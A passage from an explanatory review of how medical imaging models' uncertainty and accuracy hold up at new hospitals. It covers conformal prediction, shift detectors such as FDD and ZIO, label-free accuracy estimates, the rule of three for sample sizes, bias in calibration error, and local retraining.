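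The threshold is also sensitive to which cases are labelled. The labelled fifth contained only about 30 cancers, so keeping 98% of them means keeping all 30. The lowest-scoring cancer therefore sets the threshold for the whole programme, and another random fifth could give a quite different one. This may be part of the reason ordinary training missed the 98% target.

The trained model remained useful at another institution, but the experiment did not test whether a certificate from one institution holds at another. Each new programme would need its own labelled examinations. In the Canadian data, a normal result counted as cancer-free only after at least two years without a cancer appearing between screenings, so a programme without an archive would have to wait that long.

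### The value of a failed guarantee

Olsson and colleagues argue that conformal prediction is useful even where its guarantee fails, because a laboratory can take the failure as a sign that the model needs recalibrating. The argument has some merit, since the intended error rate is set in advance and a laboratory with some labelled cases can test whether the actual rate is higher. Larger failures take fewer cases to detect. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the failure would need about 20 labelled photographs for a fall in coverage from 90% to 65.7%, as in the eye study, and about 190 for the fall to 84.2% in the skin study.

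But the alarm works only if someone checks the coverage. Until then, the sets look as trustworthy as before, and a doctor who sees "99.9% confidence" has no reason to doubt it. An alarm based on average coverage can also miss an important failure. In the eye study, the larger network with the adaptive score covered 90.7% of external cases against a 95% target, but only 75.0% of cases with severe disease.

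A laboratory could also use labelled cases to detect a drop in ordinary accuracy, but with conformal prediction it can use the same cases to calculate a new cut-off. The 10 to 49 biopsies that revealed the problem in the prostate study would be enough for a promise of 90%, although a cut-off based on so few cases would be imprecise. A promise of 99.9% for both benign tissue and cancer would take at least 999 local biopsies of each.

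## Checking a model's uncertainty at a new hospital

A hospital that installs a model soon has thousands of its own images, but labelling each one takes a specialist's time. Some checks therefore use only the images and the model's outputs. They can quickly show that something has changed, and sometimes give signs that the model may have become less accurate. But the hospital needs labelled cases to find out how often the model's confident answers are wrong.

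### Comparing a batch of slides with the home data

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, proposed the Fréchet Domain Distance (FDD), which compares a whole batch of slides with a reference batch. Their network learns from slide labels and gives each tile a weight that determines how much it counts towards the slide's diagnosis. The calculation has three steps:

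1. For each slide, average the features of the 64 tiles with the highest weights.
2. For each batch, calculate the average μ of these slide features and a matrix C that describes how they vary together.
3. Compare the two batches with the formula

FDD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the average moves from 10 to 12 and the standard deviation from 2 to 3, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. A move from 10 to 8 would give the same distance, even if one move made the slides harder to classify and the other made them easier.

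Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained ten versions of the network to find breast cancer in 770 lymph-node slides from the Camelyon collections. They compared 629 other Camelyon slides with 302 slides from a Swedish hospital, and with four overlapping subsets of those 302. For each version, they correlated the distance with the drop in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score for yes-or-no answers that is 1 for perfect results and 0 for chance.

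| Measure | Average correlation with the loss | Standard deviation over ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| FDD | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Representation shift (another feature comparison) | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble, average entropy | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Single network, average confidence | −0.29 | 0.46 |

On average, the change in a single network's confidence correlated with the change in its performance in the wrong direction. FDD did much better, but each correlation rests on only five overlapping groups of slides, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues chose 64 tiles because that number worked best on the same data. FDD also doesn't show whether a change in the data helps or hurts performance. For example, the network did better on the Swedish ductal cancers than on the Camelyon slides.

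Some of FDD's correlation with the losses could also come from the number of slides in each group. Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) explain in *HistoFID* that a Fréchet distance calculated from N samples is too high by roughly c/N, where c depends on the network that supplies the features. This error is larger for smaller groups, and the two smallest Swedish groups, 68 slides of lobular cancer and 141 from operations to remove the armpit lymph nodes, also had the two largest losses.

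A hospital can't interpret a raw distance without a reference value either. When Bhat and colleagues compared two halves of one breast collection, the distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on which of six networks supplied the features. They suggest dividing each distance by the distance between two halves of the home collection, using equal numbers of images throughout. After this correction, the distance between their own collection and TCGA was 7 to 17 times the distance between halves, depending on the network. This range is narrower, but still too wide to use the same alarm level for every network.

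### A detector that needs no training

A batch can look normal overall and still contain a few slides that the model should never receive. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZIO, which detects such slides using a foundation model trained on slides and text. For each diagnosis the classifier can assign, ZIO needs one example slide and a few phrases that name the disease. It averages the features of the slide and the phrases into a prototype. A new slide's score is its similarity to the closest prototype, and a low score marks the slide as unfamiliar.

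Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. In the main test, the familiar slides came from CPTAC and showed the two common lung cancers that Dolezal and colleagues studied. The last column below gives the share of unfamiliar slides that ZIO would fail to flag if the laboratory accepted false alarms on 5% of these lung cancer slides.

| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC | Missed |
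|---|---|---|
| Antibody stains instead of H&E | 0.9996 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma), CPTAC | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer, CPTAC | 0.987 | 6.4% |
| Breast cancer, CPTAC | 0.951 | 25.1% |
| Melanoma, TCGA | 0.945 | 34.1% |
| Womb cancer, CPTAC | 0.937 | 37.7% |

ZIO had a higher average AUROC than all 40 methods it was compared with. In five tests on other cancers, it scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than Mahalanobis distance, one of the strongest of those methods. The comparison may have favoured ZIO, because Kahya and colleagues ran the other methods on a network designed for images but gave it lists of features. In a separate test on rare lung cancers, which a lung laboratory is more likely to receive than brain tumours, ZIO's AUROC was 0.87.

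The results above are for a version that uses one set of features for the whole slide. A second version works from tiles, and its scores seem to depend partly on where a slide came from. Its AUROC for colon cancer was 0.81 on slides from CPTAC, the source of the lung slides, but 0.92 and 0.96 on slides from two other collections. Such a detector could raise many false alarms at a new hospital. Kahya and colleagues also had lung cancers from the other collections, but did not report how often ZIO would flag them using the CPTAC examples. The whole-slide version looks safer, since its AUROC for breast cancer was between 0.951 and 0.957 in all three collections.

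### Shifts without harm and harm without an obvious shift

Feature distances add up every change in the images, including changes that don't affect the diagnosis. Suppose a network measures stain darkness and nucleus size but uses only nucleus size for its diagnosis. A stain that shifts darkness by five standard deviations produces a large distance but changes no diagnoses. A shift of half a standard deviation in apparent nucleus size produces a small distance but could change many borderline diagnoses.

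Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a real case of harmless shift. They applied a pathology model without further training to lymph-node tiles from the five Camelyon17 hospitals, with three hospitals as the reference. The other two differed greatly from the reference, with a Mahalanobis distance about 130 times its normal variation at the first and 270 times at the second. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second, despite the larger distance.

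The model's average confidence did separate the two hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured it as

M = (2/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

where pᵢ is the tumour probability for tile i. M fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital with the loss and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They checked 20 batches from each hospital, but this is still a comparison of only two sites. The sign can also mislead. M falls when images move towards the boundary between the classes, but it rises when they move far into the wrong class. In the retinal study by Band and colleagues, most methods were less uncertain about the Indian images although they made more errors on them.

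A real medical change can also leave a model's usual performance measure, AUROC, almost unchanged. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group in date order, including some from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A detector that combined image features with the model's outputs flagged the pandemic's first wave after a delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. An average like this can hide a problem with a single finding. In a simulated change of hospital site, the scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

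The opposite problem arises when every image resembles the training images but the mix of patients changes. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease. It detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity. The lowest figure is imprecise because that group had only 261 test images. But if a hospital mainly treats patients from a group for which the network performs badly, it will miss more disease there, even though no single image looks unusual.

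Koch and colleagues detected some of these changes by training a second network to tell home images from new ones. If the network can do this on images it has not seen, the two groups differ. With 1,000 training images, this test detected a change in image quality 47% of the time from 50 new images and 96% of the time from 200. A change in the proportion of men and women was much harder to detect, and the test found it 79% of the time even with 30,000 training images and 500 new images.

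A detector also needs input suited to the kind of change. In tests on 250 mammography examinations, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* found that comparing the model's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The outputs worked better for changes in disease frequency. The paper combines the two to work out what has changed. It estimates the new disease frequency from the outputs, resamples the home images to match it, and compares the features again. If a difference remains, the appearance of the images must have changed too. This method depends on a good frequency estimate, and similar estimates failed badly in the scanner experiment by Gao and colleagues.

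*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, notes that most research detects shifts without measuring their effect on performance. An alarm from such a detector gives a hospital reason to label some cases, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is performing well.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels for the new images. If a model's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence on those images equals its expected accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues built a tool called MOVAL on this idea (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026). Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so MOVAL uses labelled home images to fit a separate correction for each class. It then combines several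 confidence scores.

MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, but its estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases found, were off by 15.8. These averages combine tests on skin lesions from seven outside collections with tests on distorted everyday photographs. For outlines on MRI scans, the estimated Dice score was off by 3.4 points for the heart and 7.7 for prostates and brain lesions. Many of these tests also used artificial distortions.

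An error of 16 points in sensitivity is too large for a hospital worried about missed cancers. More fundamentally, the method assumes that a correction fitted at the original hospital still holds at the new one. If accuracy falls but the model's confidences stay the same, as in the invented example near the start, the estimate will not change. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), which ranks chest X-ray models without labels, still describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem.

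### How many labelled cases a check needs

Suppose a hospital labels n cases on which the model was confident and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 100 confident answers and no errors, the error rate could still be 3%. To support a rate below 1%, the hospital needs 300 confident answers with no errors.

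The hospital will often need more than 300 labelled cases. If the model is confident about three-quarters of cases, getting 300 confident answers takes about 400 labelled cases. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need about 470 confident answers in total, with no further errors, to get back below 1%. A good model can easily fail the first attempt, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 answers.

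The cases also have to be independent and relevant to the question. Three hundred tiles from three slides don't count as 300 cases, because a fault in one slide can affect all its tiles. Only cases with cancer count towards an estimate of how often the model confidently misses cancer. If one screening examination in 100 shows cancer, collecting 300 such cases would take about 30,000 examinations.

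Large failures take far fewer cases to detect. Olsson and colleagues detected a change of scanner or laboratory with 10 to 49 biopsies. A small sample can therefore be enough to reject a model, but not to show that its confident errors are rare.

### Why small samples inflate the calibration error

The ECE needs even more care because it counts every bin's gap as positive, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 cases confidences close to 0.8, and the hospital sorts them into ten bins of ten. A typical bin will have seven, eight or nine right answers, and the average ECE will be about 0.10, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 cases, it would still be about 0.03. For comparison, in the test by Mehrtens and colleagues, a single network's ECE on slides from new scanners was 0.038.

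*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias is larger for better-calibrated models. A hospital that compares its ECE from 100 cases with a developer's ECE from 10,000 could wrongly conclude that calibration has got worse. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) tested several ways to calculate the ECE and advised against using any of them on very small samples. Many of the methods performed similarly above about 300 cases.

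Another way to reduce the bias is to subtract the gap expected by chance. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does this for the squared error. In a bin with m cases, the corrected value is

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (m − 1)

With four times as many bins, the uncorrected estimate needs about four times as many cases, but the corrected one needs only about twice as many.

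A hospital with few labels may do better to just compare the model's average confidence with its overall accuracy. If accuracy is 80%, the margin of error on that figure is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 cases and about 4 with 400. The comparison would detect a generally overconfident model, but it could miss one that is overconfident about tumours and underconfident about healthy tissue.

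### Recalibrating or retraining with local labels

If the check reveals a problem, the hospital can use the same labels to help fix it, as long as it sets some cases aside to test the result. The simplest fix changes only one or two numbers, such as a temperature or a constant added to the logits. Unlike a temperature fitted at the developer's site, these numbers are fitted to the new hospital's own images. But changing them can't make the model recognise tissue that it misidentifies.

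Peyret, Pozin and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter automatic detection of invasive carcinoma on breast whole slide images*, trained a 50-layer convolutional network and a second classifier on 952 slides from one hospital, then continued training on 72 slides from another. The two hospitals used scanners from different manufacturers that recorded different levels of detail. They call the second round of training "calibration", but it changes the network itself and is unrelated to whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

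| Test tiles | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy of always answering "no carcinoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| New hospital | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The last column, calculated from the published tile counts, gives context for the other figures. Only 8% of the new hospital's test tiles showed carcinoma, so a model that never reported cancer would have an accuracy of 0.92 there, which makes the retrained model's 0.96 less impressive than it looks. Still, the retrained model found 88% of the carcinoma tiles, and 71% of its positive answers were right. Retraining did improve the model at the new hospital, but at the original hospital it was now hardly better than one that never reported cancer. A group of hospitals that retrained in this way would need a separate model for each site.

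The carcinoma tiles in the new hospital's test set came from only four patients, so the results could be quite different with other patients. The whole-slide results don't help, because the two hospitals' figures seem to have been swapped. The detection rate published for the original hospital is 90.9%, which is impossible with its 17 carcinoma slides but matches 20 of the new hospital's 22. Peyret and colleagues also did not compare their model with one trained only on the 72 new slides, or test whether its probabilities were reliable. After retraining, a hospital would have to check the model's confidence again from the beginning.

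### Checks after installation

Koch and colleagues (2024) explain that manufacturers must keep monitoring medical devices after sale. They describe stricter monitoring duties under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, and American plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to a model in advance. However, the hospital holds the images and diagnoses needed for a local check.

The studies of shift detection and retraining described here all used archived images. None followed a hospital that acted on an alarm while patients were waiting for results, so they don't show whether the warning would come early enough to prevent harm. It might come too late, because detecting a shift can take thousands of images. In one simulation by Kore and colleagues, samples of 500 X-rays never revealed a rise in the proportion of men, while samples of 4,000 revealed it once the rise reached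 40%. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.
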